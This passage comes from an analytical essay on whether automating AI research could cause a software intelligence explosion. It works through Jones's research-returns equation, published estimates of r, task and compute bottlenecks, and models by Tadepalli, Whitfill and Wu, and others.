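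In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could transform economic growth, considers it much more likely than before that AI research will be fully automated soon, because AI is already better at it than Davidson had thought and is improving faster. Davidson considers an intelligence explosion only moderately more likely, because it requires a feedback loop strong enough to keep accelerating with computing power held fixed, and the recent speed-up took place while computing power was still growing. Davidson also notes that some of the speed-up came from new training methods that made progress easier for a while.

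### How long it takes to recognise acceleration

These disagreements partly reflect how little data there is. Li and colleagues calculated how much would be enough under very favourable conditions. In their model, AI improves in separate steps that arrive at random times. Each step raises ability by the same percentage, and steps tend to arrive sooner as ability rises. The strength of this feedback corresponds to a growth exponent p of 1.39. The initial rate of progress would double ability about every 4.5 months. If the steps are extremely small, the randomness averages out and ability reaches infinity after 16.7 months. Li and colleagues chose these numbers as illustrations, not forecasts.

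An observer must then decide whether the steps arrive at a constant average rate, as in exponential growth, or at an accelerating one. The observer knows exactly when every step arrives, what the starting rate is, and how strong any acceleration would be. The test counts as reliable once the chance of error is at most 5% in either case. The table shows how many steps this takes and how much time is then left before the model's singularity. Its last column gives the range for the date of the singularity, counted from the start.

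| Size of each step | Steps needed | Average time to reach a verdict | Time left (90% range) | Date of singularity (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 9.4 to 10.8 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 4.4 to 6.9 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 0.9 to 2.8 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.1 to 0.6 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months |

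When progress comes in 1% steps, an observer needs 130 of them to tell whether it is accelerating, and then has about ten months left on average. When each step doubles ability, the observer needs only nine but has 1.7 months left on average. Each doubling is stronger evidence because it shortens the expected wait for the next step by 24%, compared with 0.4% for a 1% step, but large steps are rare. When steps are small, halving their size raises the number needed by only about 60% and makes them arrive twice as often, so the observer can tell sooner.

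Real observers are in a worse position because they see only the scores of models that each combine many improvements, and new leading models arrive months apart. Their data therefore look more like the lower rows of the table, even if the underlying research advances in small steps. They also have to estimate the original rate of progress. Li and colleagues suggest but have not proved that this alone would require about 60% more steps. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of steps would guarantee a reliable answer.

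The test is also easier than the problem facing forecasters in late 2026, because it compares steady growth with growth that has been accelerating since the first observation. Li and colleagues do not test acceleration that starts at an unknown time, or compare continuing acceleration with a single jump to a faster rate, which is the main alternative at Anthropic. However, someone with evidence beyond the arrival times, such as the internal data METR can access, might recognise an acceleration earlier than the table suggests.

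Even an observer who knows that growth is hyperbolic may be unable to predict when the singularity will occur. If each step doubles ability, the 90% range runs from 9.7 to 31.9 months, because an unusually long or short wait for an early step shifts the timing of every later one. As the singularity approaches, the range shrinks only in proportion to the expected time left. It is about six to twenty months when the expected time left is twelve months, and about two to seven weeks when it is one month.

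All of this assumes a known growth exponent. When Li and colleagues instead let the exponent vary according to a published range of estimates for the returns to research, r, they find about a 26% chance that no singularity occurs. If one does occur, the median wait is 17 months, with a 15% chance that it takes more than five years and a 7% chance that it takes more than ten. The average wait is infinite, because exponents barely above 1 put the singularity almost arbitrarily far into the future.

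## Feedback from AI research and diminishing returns

The growth exponent of 1.39 in the example from Li and colleagues comes from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how research raises productivity in a whole economy. Forecasters now apply the equation to AI companies, with AI systems in place of human researchers. In this version, better software increases the supply of research labour, but each further improvement takes more labour to find. Progress keeps accelerating only if the supply of labour grows faster than the difficulty of the work.

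### Jones's equation

The equation gives the speed at which a technology improves:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

For AI, A is usually the efficiency of the software, so doubling A halves the computation needed for a given task. L is the number of researchers, and the constant δ reflects how productive they are. The exponents λ and β stand for two kinds of diminishing returns.

The exponent λ determines how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. In practice they duplicate some of each other's work and spend time coordinating, which Ord calls the "stepping-on-toes effect", so λ should be at most 1. If λ is 0.5, a lab needs four times as many researchers to make progress twice as fast.

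The exponent β describes how much harder ideas become to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives its percentage growth rate, δL^λ A^(−β). If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate for a fixed number of researchers. A then grows linearly if the number of researchers stays fixed, and can grow exponentially only if that number keeps rising.

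For A to grow at a constant percentage rate, the growth of L^λ must exactly offset the decline of A^(−β). This happens when A grows λ/β times as fast as the staff, a ratio called the returns to research, r. If r is 0.5, a staff that grows by 10% a year improves the technology by about 5% a year.

Now suppose that AI does all the research and runs on a fixed amount of hardware, C. The number of automated researchers is L = CA, because doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many of them. Putting CA in place of L gives

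dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Everything in front of A is constant, so this is the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p with p = 1 + λ − β. Growth is hyperbolic if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r is above 1. If r is 1, growth is exponential, and if r is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls.

In a report for the research organisation Forethought, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the threshold with imaginary AI researchers that each write one paper a month. At first there is one researcher, and doubling efficiency takes two papers, so the first doubling takes two months. The same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, they finish it in a month and a half. If each doubling keeps taking 50% more papers than the one before, the doubling times shrink by a quarter each time and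 add up to eight months. But if each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, the first three take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last.

Full automation would also cause a one-off jump in speed, whatever the value of r, because L would rise suddenly. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens a day, and that an AI uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher a working day. If expert-level AI needed no more compute to run than current models, the company could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while leading AI companies employ thousands.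 If λ were 0.5, going from 2,000 researchers to 20 million would make progress 100 times as fast, assuming that research needed no other inputs.

After such a jump, progress can stay fast for a while even if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which r is 0.7 and software efficiency first doubles in one month once AI has taken over the research. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows, but software efficiency still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. If r were 3 instead, the second doubling would take 19 days and the fifth less than five days.

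### A worked example

Chan and colleagues averaged estimates for three fields of AI research and got λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. (The growth exponent p is also 1.39, but only because β happens to be close to 1.) Suppose that software efficiency is growing at a rate of one doubling every 4.5 months at the moment when AI takes over the research. The growth rate then starts at 0.693/4.5, or 15.4% a month, and the formula for the finite-time singularity gives

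t* = 1 / (0.39 × 0.154) = 16.7 months

The table compares this case with two others that have the same initial growth rate and the same β. Lowering λ to 1.01 makes r exactly 1, and lowering it to 0.81 makes r about 0.8. Each entry in the table is the factor by which efficiency has grown.

| Months since AI took over | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| 12 | 4.8 | 6.3 | 26 |
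| 16 | 7.4 | 11.8 | about 4,100 |
| 16.7 | 7.9 | 13.0 | infinite |

After six months, the fastest curve is only about 35% above the slowest. After sixteen, it is more than 500 times as high.

Chan and colleagues assume that the first full doubling takes 4.5 months. Growth must start slightly slower because it speeds up during that doubling, and Li and colleagues calculate that this moves the singularity from 16.7 to 19.0 months. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at the original pace would take about five weeks.

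The λ of 1.40 looks odd, because duplicated work should keep λ at or below 1. Taken literally, it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. The estimate can be this high because the data barely constrain λ by itself. If research effort and efficiency have both grown at steady rates, those rates determine the ratio of λ to β, but any pair of values with that ratio fits equally well.

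*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) developed the kind of estimate that Chan and colleagues use, with a method that allows λ to take any positive value. For computer vision, the method gives a central value of 1.41 for λ, with a 90% interval from 0.29 to 6.0, and an interval for β from 0.22 to 4.1. A λ of 1.40 is near the middle of a very wide range, so it isn't evidence that larger numbers of researchers make each other more productive.

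Even someone who knew r exactly could not say when the model reaches infinity, because the forecast also depends on λ. If r stays at 1.39 and λ is 1, the highest value that the usual reasoning allows, β has to be 0.72 and the singularity comes after 23.3 months. If λ is 0.5 instead, it comes after 46.6 months.

### Evidence that ideas get harder to find

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured diminishing returns across a range of industries in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They found that sustaining Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Farming and drug development also needed more and more research to keep up the same rate of progress.

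For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues found that research input grew by 5.15% a year between 1948 and 2014, while productivity grew by 1.41%. In total, research input rose nearly thirtyfold and productivity about 2.5-fold. Assuming λ is 1, they put β at about 3.1, which makes r about 0.32. If AI software were like that, the feedback loop would die out quickly.

But ideas can get much harder to find while r stays well above 1. Eth and Davidson cite Davidson's earlier estimates that r has been about 7 for computing hardware over its history, and about 5 for graphics processors between 2006 and 2022. Chip research came to need far more people, but chips improved by much more than the research effort grew. These figures may be somewhat too high. They also count all research spending, including equipment, and the returns would be lower if only the number of researchers grew. Still,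 they show that diminishing returns, meaning a β above zero, are not enough to refute the third premise. Refuting it would require β to be larger than λ.

Erdil and colleagues reanalysed the productivity data and got a similar r of about 0.25, but they doubt that the data can support much of a conclusion. Research input and productivity both rose so steadily that 67 years of figures are worth only about three independent observations for separating λ from β. They could not even rule out, by the usual statistical standards, that research input had no effect on productivity. The good reasons to believe that research matters to the economy come from outside this dataset.

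### Estimates for software

Chess programs provide some of the best data on software. Developers have updated the open-source program Stockfish frequently since 2013 and test proposed changes on a shared platform that records the number of tests. Erdil and colleagues measured how much less computation each version needed to play as well as earlier ones, and used the number of tests per day as their measure of research input.

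Efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, so dividing one by the other gives r = 2.4. This shortcut works only if both have grown at steady rates for long enough. Fitting Jones's equation to the whole history, including a jump in 2020 when Stockfish began to use a neural network, gives r = 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. The two estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold of 1. The second is more reliable, but it does not establish that r is below 1. Tests also use computing power, so their number is an imperfect measure of research labour.

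For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over several years, and they measured research input by the number of people publishing papers in each field. With so little data, the result depends partly on their starting assumptions. They initially treated values of r above and below 1 as equally likely, with a 90% range from 0.03 to 37, and a single average growth rate narrowed that range a great deal.

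Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, applied the same approach to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of papers. They also made a second estimate for language models from OpenAI's staff and computing power after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. At continuously compounded rates, spending on compute grew by about 130% a year and staff by about 85%. With compute given two thirds of the weight, the combined input grew by about 115%. Training efficiency grew by about 110%, which gives an r of roughly 0.96.

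Eth and Davidson started from the estimate for computer vision and added a rough one for algorithms in general. The typical algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7%, which suggests an r of 4. After adjusting upward for improvements made after a model's main training and for new abilities that efficiency figures miss, they arrived at a best guess of 1 to 4. They then lowered this range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had growing amounts of computing power for experiments, which a software intelligence explosion would lack.

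Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Forethought, 2025) simulates progress after full automation with computing power held constant, using a central value of 1.2. They call the model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and have little confidence in its specific numbers.

| Estimate | Measure of progress | Measure of research | r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
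| Bloom and colleagues, US economy | Productivity | Spending, adjusted for wages | 0.32 | not given |
| Erdil and colleagues, chess | Efficiency of Stockfish | Tests per day | 0.83 | about 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Erdil and colleagues, linear programming | Efficiency of solvers | Authors of papers | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Erdil and colleagues, computer vision | Training efficiency | Authors of papers | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
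| Erdil and colleagues, reinforcement learning | Data needed for training | Authors of papers | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Erdil and colleagues, logic solvers | Efficiency of solvers | Authors of papers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Ho and Whitfill, three fields of AI | Software efficiency | Papers | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.38 to 3.21 across the fields |
| Ho and Whitfill, OpenAI | Training efficiency | Staff and compute | 0.96 | not given |
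| Davidson and Houlden | Judgement | Judgement | 1.2 | not given |
| Eth and Davidson | Several measures and judgement | Several measures and judgement | 1 to 4, or 0.5 to 2 with fixed hardware | not given |

Several of these rows are not independent. Three cover computer vision, for example, and the two based on judgement draw on the same small body of evidence as the rest. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate studies would be.

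### What an interval around 1 allows

Most of the intervals for software include 1, and values above 1 lead to very different curves from values below it. For one of Ho and Whitfill's three fields, the interval runs from 0.38 to 2.71. Suppose again that β is 1.01 and that efficiency is doubling every 4.5 months when AI takes over the research. With a value of 0.38, efficiency grows less than fivefold in 16.7 months, and its growth keeps slowing. With 2.71, efficiency becomes infinite in less than four months.

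Growth curves take longer to separate when r is closer to 1. With r at 0.9, efficiency grows 23-fold in two years, and with r at 1.1 it grows about 100-fold. The second curve reaches infinity only after more than five years. A forecast of the first two years therefore depends on how far r is from 1, as well as on whether it is above or below 1.

The intervals also leave out uncertainty about whether the research input is the right one. Erdil and colleagues point out that a narrow measure, such as the number of people working on leading chess programs, usually grows faster than a broad one because it starts from a smaller base. If the right input for computer vision were a wider group that had grown half as fast as the number of authors in the table, r would be about twice as high. Language models also rely on discoveries made elsewhere. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections,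 which pass information past some of a network's layers and came to language models from computer vision.

### From human research to AI research

All these estimates describe research by people, at a time when computing power was growing quickly. Some software improvements may have worked only because of that growth. Chan and colleagues mention the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which brings large gains when developers train a model with a lot of computing power but fairly small gains when they use little. If researchers kept finding new ideas because each increase in computing power made more of them possible, r would be lower once computing power stopped growing.

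In one simple model from Ho and Whitfill, computing power for experiments provides two thirds of the effect of research input. The value of r that counts for a software intelligence explosion is then only a third of the measured one, which pushes all their central estimates below 1. The right size of this correction depends on how easily researchers can make do with fewer or smaller experiments. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* makes a similar objection to models in which research labour alone drives progress, but notes that holding computing power fixed is a cautious assumption, since companies would probably keep buying chips.

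Another difficulty is that the estimates for AI mostly track how efficiently developers can *train* a model, while the number of automated researchers depends on how efficiently chips can *run* one. Better training can still help, because a company can use the savings to train a more capable model. To fit this into the equation, Chan and colleagues have to assume that the increase in ability is worth a proportional increase in the number of researchers, an assumption they call "potentially questionable".

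Chan and colleagues suggest that mediocre researchers, however many there are, may be unable to replace one genius. If so, making a model smarter could add more to research than spending the same efficiency gain on extra copies, and the true r would be higher than the estimates. Ho and Whitfill agree that the returns to intelligence might be very high, but point out that the output would then have to be measured as intelligence too. Intelligence may have grown much more slowly than efficiency, which would lower r. They have little evidence on either point.

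Jones's equation itself may not hold if AI research is fully automated. Economists have tested it mainly on economies where research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, whereas full automation could multiply the research labour in AI by thousands almost at once. The equation sets no limit on how fast a large enough staff can work. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many brilliant researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries have to come before others. The delay between one generation of AI and the next, including the time needed to train a new model, could therefore slow progress even if r is high.

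Better statistics on past research cannot resolve most of these questions. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments instead, such as giving researchers randomly chosen budgets of computing power and measuring how many improvements they find. This would at least separate the effects of labour and compute, which are mixed together in historical data. The results might still not apply to AI systems that do research, or to the largest models, which few organisations can afford to train.

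### How forecasters use the estimates

Eth and Davidson concluded in 2025 that a software intelligence explosion was "at least decently likely" if hardware stayed fixed and people did not deliberately slow it down, though they were not confident either way. If it happened, they thought software might eventually double every few days. They also expected r to fall below 1 eventually, because there is a limit to how much software can improve on a given set of chips.

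Chan and colleagues reached a similar view in a September 2026 paper. The group of 22 includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. They describe the evidence as preliminary and partly indirect, but think it points to returns high enough for radical acceleration. They also think the help researchers get from the newest systems is approaching the level at which progress could sustain its own acceleration. The paper should not count as a separate confirmation of the earlier work, because Eth and Davidson are co-authors and its numbers come from Ho and Whitfill. Ho and Whitfill are more doubtful that their estimates can support such a conclusion.

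The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, tries to simulate the whole feedback loop in its AI Futures Model, released in December 2025. Simple versions of Jones's model begin on the day AI takes over all AI research, but the AI Futures Model starts earlier, when people still do much of the work. In the model, AI first takes over coding, which lets a company run experiments with less human labour. It then takes over the choice of experiments, which depends on a skill the group calls research taste. Better AI improves both coding and research taste, so progress can speed up gradually before automation is complete.

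A simulation like this can use evidence from the years before full automation, such as how much AI already speeds up programmers. But it needs more assumptions than the simple equation, and its forecasts still depend heavily on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, counts the group's work among the models based on Jones's equation and argues that these models leave out a second condition, which is that AI must take on new research tasks quickly enough.

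The writer Ramez Naam is much more sceptical. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself and expects very rapid progress, but estimates the strength of this feedback loop at roughly 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is just enough for it to sustain itself. This is well below even Ho and Whitfill's estimates after their correction for computing power. One of his reasons is that keeping up the pace of progress takes exponentially more resources. Noah Smith, who published the essay on the blog Noahpinion, found the case well argued but noted that it rests on many assumptions.

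Naam also wrote in September 2026 that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. METR later found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. This finding weakens this part of Naam's argument, but it does not show that r is above 1, because Anthropic's computing power was still growing.

A growing need for resources does not show that r is below 1. In Jones's equation, steady exponential progress requires exponentially growing research whenever β is above zero, even if r is 5. Whether r is below 1 depends on how fast the technology improves relative to the research input, and that comparison depends on how progress is measured. Erdil and colleagues warn that it is often unclear whether to use a measure of progress itself, its logarithm or its exponential.

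Chess shows how large the difference can be. Erdil and colleagues convert Elo ratings to efficiency by counting a gain of about 99 points as a doubling. Suppose a program rated 3,000 gains 50 points a year while research on it grows by 20% a year, compounded continuously. Its efficiency grows by 35% a year, so dividing the growth rates gives r = 1.75. But the rating itself rises by only 1.7% in the first year, which gives an r of about 0.08. These values differ by a factor of about 20 even though they describe the same games, so a change of axis could create or remove a shortfall of five to ten times.

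Some axes are still better than others. The threshold of r = 1 comes from the assumption L = CA, so it applies only if doubling A doubles the supply of research labour. Running efficiency meets that condition almost by definition, but an Elo rating or a benchmark index does not, so anyone who uses one has to work out how much research labour each extra point represents before comparing the result with 1. A sceptic can still reply that doubling the number of copies adds little if the copies are poor at choosing research problems. Choosing a better axis cannot settle that disagreement, because it is about how useful AI researchers are.

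## Bottlenecks in research tasks, computing power and human work

A lab's research can speed up only as much as its slowest essential part allows, however many AI researchers the lab can run. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Suppose a project takes a person 100 hours and AI can do 90 hours of that work instantly. The remaining work still takes 10 hours, so the project goes at most ten times as fast. If AI can do 99 hours of the work instantly, the project goes at most a hundred times as fast.

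Real AI systems also take time to work. If AI does 90 hours of a 100-hour project in a tenth of the time humans would need, and humans do the other 10 hours, the project takes 19 hours, which is only about five times as fast.

Automating the last few hours of human work raises the limit on the speedup the most. Going from 50% automation to 90% raises the limit from two to ten, while going from 90% to 99% raises it from ten to a hundred. If improvements in AI halve the share of work left to people every year, the limit doubles every year, and research can keep getting faster even though people remain essential. To refute the fourth premise, one therefore has to show that some step in research is slow today and will stay slow.

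### How well one kind of work can replace another

The limit of ten assumes that a project needs its parts in fixed proportions. In practice, a lab can often make up for a shortage of one kind of work with more of another. For example, it can have AI test twenty versions of an idea instead of having a person think hard about which is best. Economists measure this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which producers change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%.

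A standard formula for combining two equally important inputs is

Y = [½X^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Let X be the work that AI does, L the work that people do, and Y the research that results. Suppose all three start at 1, and X then rises to 100 while L stays the same. If σ is 0.5, Y rises only to 1.98, and no further increase in X can raise it above 2. If σ is 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function that Cotra used, and Y rises to 10. If σ is 2, Y rises to about 30. A fixed amount of one input puts an upper limit on Y only when σ is below 1, which is when the inputs are complements.

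The same reasoning gives a general limit on research speed. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli shows that if AI cannot do a share h of research tasks, unlimited AI labour can multiply research speed by at most (1/h)^(1/(1−σ)), assuming that people move to those tasks.

| σ | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% | AI can do 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
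| 0.3 | 2.7 | 27 | 720 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.61 | 6 | 366 | 134,000 |

The simple limits of ten and a hundred are thus the strictest case. Human work is still essential at a σ of 0.5, but 90% automation could then speed up research a hundredfold. The limit is very sensitive to σ, which nobody has measured well for research tasks.

### Why slow tasks come to govern growth

Aghion, Jones and Jones stress that slow but essential tasks eventually determine how fast the whole can grow. Suppose that, in the formula above, σ is 0.5, AI's half of the work doubles every year, and the human half stays the same. Total research then grows by 33% in the first year, 20% in the second and 11% in the third. After five years, it has nearly doubled and can barely grow any further. Extrapolating from the first year's growth would have predicted a fourfold increase by then.

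Spending shifts toward the human half, which accounts for 50% of costs at the start and 97% after five years, because AI's half has become so cheap. This effect, called Baumol's cost disease after the economist William Baumol, explains why automating a task makes that task matter less. Aghion, Jones and Jones argue that explosive growth is possible if AI takes over all the tasks in producing both goods and ideas, because no slow tasks would then remain to limit growth.

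Parts of an AI system can limit each other in the same way. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) considers a system with two processes, only one of which AI can help to improve. If each process uses half the computation, making one infinitely efficient only doubles the efficiency of the whole system. Some processes also have limited room to improve. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can improve by a factor of two at most.

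Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI progress speeds up further progress for a while, then stalls until AI can help with whatever has become the bottleneck. A forecaster would see real acceleration during a spurt and could easily mistake it for the start of an explosion.

### Weak links in the whole economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call slow essential tasks "weak links". They estimate that if private businesses in the United States had automated no further tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the growth in productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. Machines would have kept improving at the tasks they already did, but the other tasks would have limited output. The estimate assumes a σ of 0.3, and with a σ of 0.1 it falls to 57%. It also relies on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks businesses had automated and when,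 a method of measurement that Jones and Tonetti call "heroic".

They calculate how much GDP would rise if machines did all the work of a given kind with infinite productivity. For software, which makes up about 2% of American GDP, the rise would be only about 2% with a σ of 0.5, and less with 0.3. For cognitive work worth a third of GDP, the rise would be less than 20% with a σ of 0.3 and 50% with 0.5, while with 0.75 GDP would more than triple. These figures leave out any gain from people moving to the remaining tasks.

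Jones and Tonetti also simulate a future in which automation speeds up the discovery of ideas that lead to more automation. If machines keep improving at the pace of American business as a whole, economic growth rises only to about 2.5% a year by 2075. If they improve everywhere at the pace of the computer industry, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people. In the slower scenario, it makes almost no difference for 75 years whether machines will eventually do every task or people will always have to do 3% of them. After that, growth explodes in the first case and fades in the second, so forecasters could not distinguish the two cases even with decades of data.

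In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) gives an example of a weak link in research. A computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones concludes that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

AI research may be less constrained than a whole economy. AI researchers mostly work at computers, while an economy also needs people to care for the elderly, rewire buildings and run kindergartens. Research may also tolerate weak parts better than work such as surgery, where ten good steps cannot make up for one bad one, because a lab can throw away ninety-nine bad ideas and keep the best. That would make σ higher for research, provided the lab can tell which idea is best.

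### Wider automation and cheaper AI labour

Tadepalli's October 2026 paper applies the task approach to AI research itself. Like Chan and colleagues, Tadepalli doubts the implication of Jones's equation that enough mediocre researchers could replace a brilliant one. The paper therefore separates two kinds of AI progress. Progress in capability lets AI do more of the tasks in research, and progress in efficiency lets it produce more on the tasks it already does with the same computing power.

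Suppose a lab has 1,000 human researchers, AI can do 90% of the research tasks, and the lab's chips supply as much AI labour as a million researchers. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.61, the lab in Tadepalli's model produces as much research as about 207,000 people would without AI. Doubling the AI labour raises this by only 20%, and no amount of AI labour can raise it above 366,000, because people still have to do the other 10% of tasks.

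If AI can do nearly every task but the chips supply only as much labour as 1,000 researchers, the lab can produce at most as much as 2,000 people. Learning more tasks would not help, because the same chips would have to spread their work over all of them.

A software intelligence explosion therefore requires two returns to research to both exceed 1. The return on efficiency is essentially r from Jones's equation, applied to the amount of AI labour each chip supplies. The return on capability depends on the human speed limit, which is what the lab could produce with infinite AI labour. It is the number of times this limit doubles when cumulative research input doubles. The smaller return determines whether progress keeps accelerating.

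Tadepalli estimates the return on efficiency by dividing the growth rate of AI's research efficiency by the growth rate of staff at leading labs. The amount of research AI can do with a given amount of computing power has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and the number of staff has grown about 2.4-fold. Dividing the continuously compounded rates gives 1.07.

The return on capability is harder to estimate, because no outsider has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, which doubled every 131 days from 2023 to 2025, and attributes 46% of its growth to software. Based on how long 96 of METR's tasks take people, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. At these rates, better software alone reduces the share of work that only people can do by roughly 69% a year. With a σ of 0.61,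 the human speed limit rises about twentyfold a year, far faster than the research staff grew. The resulting estimate of the return on capability is 3.45.

Tadepalli then drew values for all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, 200,000 times.

| Return on | Central estimate | 95% range | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
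| Whichever is lower | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

Both conditions hold in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only span the published evidence and the data are too noisy for a precise figure. In another 37% of draws, AI takes over tasks fast enough but its labour does not become cheap enough. The reverse happens in only 7%, so in this model the tasks left to humans are the less likely obstacle.

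The central estimate for capability is fairly robust to σ. It falls only to about 1.35 even if tasks cannot replace each other at all (σ = 0). But it also depends on how much research consists of very long tasks. With that input at the low end of Tadepalli's range and σ at zero, the return is about 0.54. A widening gap between benchmark horizons and real work would also change the result, but a constant gap like the one Naam found would not, because only the growth rate enters the calculation.

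The rate of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty. Knowing it would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress lead to an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth do. Published estimates of this rate range from about 9% a year to more than threefold a year, partly because they measure different things. Only one of the four estimates that Tadepalli combines concerns the cost of *running* a model, and it comes from a small set of open models over about a year and a half.

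The model also leaves out some possibilities. It includes the computing power that runs AI researchers but not the computing power for their experiments or for training new models. It assumes that people always keep some tasks, so it cannot describe what happens after full automation. If AI became far better than any human at choosing research directions, this would count in the model only as more output on that task, even though some forecasters expect such judgement to drive an explosion.

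### Computing power for experiments

A lab could automate every task its researchers do and still have to wait for experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) treat research as a combination of labour and computing power for experiments, and ask how large σ is between the two. If σ is above 1, labour can eventually make up for the fixed supply of chips, and a software intelligence explosion needs only an r above 1. If σ is exactly 1, as in Cotra's calculation, labour provides only part of the effect of research input, so r has to be higher. With Cotra's equal weights, it would have to exceed 2. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to become *easier* to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu think this is unlikely, because a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion by themselves.

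They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of four companies, using data on OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over these years. If companies responded by increasing computing power per employee by a larger percentage than the change in relative prices, computing power and researchers are substitutes.

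In their baseline version, Whitfill and Wu get a σ of 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace computing power. But researchers may have to test ideas for improving a huge model on a model of nearly the same size, and models have grown enormously. In an alternative version, Whitfill and Wu therefore count how many experiments near the size of the leading models a company could afford. These experiments became more expensive even as computation became cheaper. This version gives a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more large experiments.

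The data can't show which version is right. Companies rarely publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed, and they acknowledge that the alternative estimate could therefore be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different split, in which OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

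The baseline estimate is fragile too. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently. They describe the results as similar, but 0.89 is below 1, the threshold under which limited computing power can stop an explosion.

One reply to the bottleneck argument is that researchers can run smaller experiments. If tests on models a thousandth of full size gave reliable answers, a lab could run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage helps only once. To escape the bottleneck, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. There is also evidence that small tests miss a lot. Tadepalli cites a study that attributes nearly all of a roughly 7,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 to changes whose benefits depend on scale. Improvements that work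 equally well at every size accounted for a factor of only 2.6.

Researchers could also choose their experiments better. If one experiment in ten currently leads to an improvement, perfect selection would make the same chips ten times as productive. The gain can't exceed tenfold unless the improvements themselves become larger. Better selection can help more in areas where most experiments fail.

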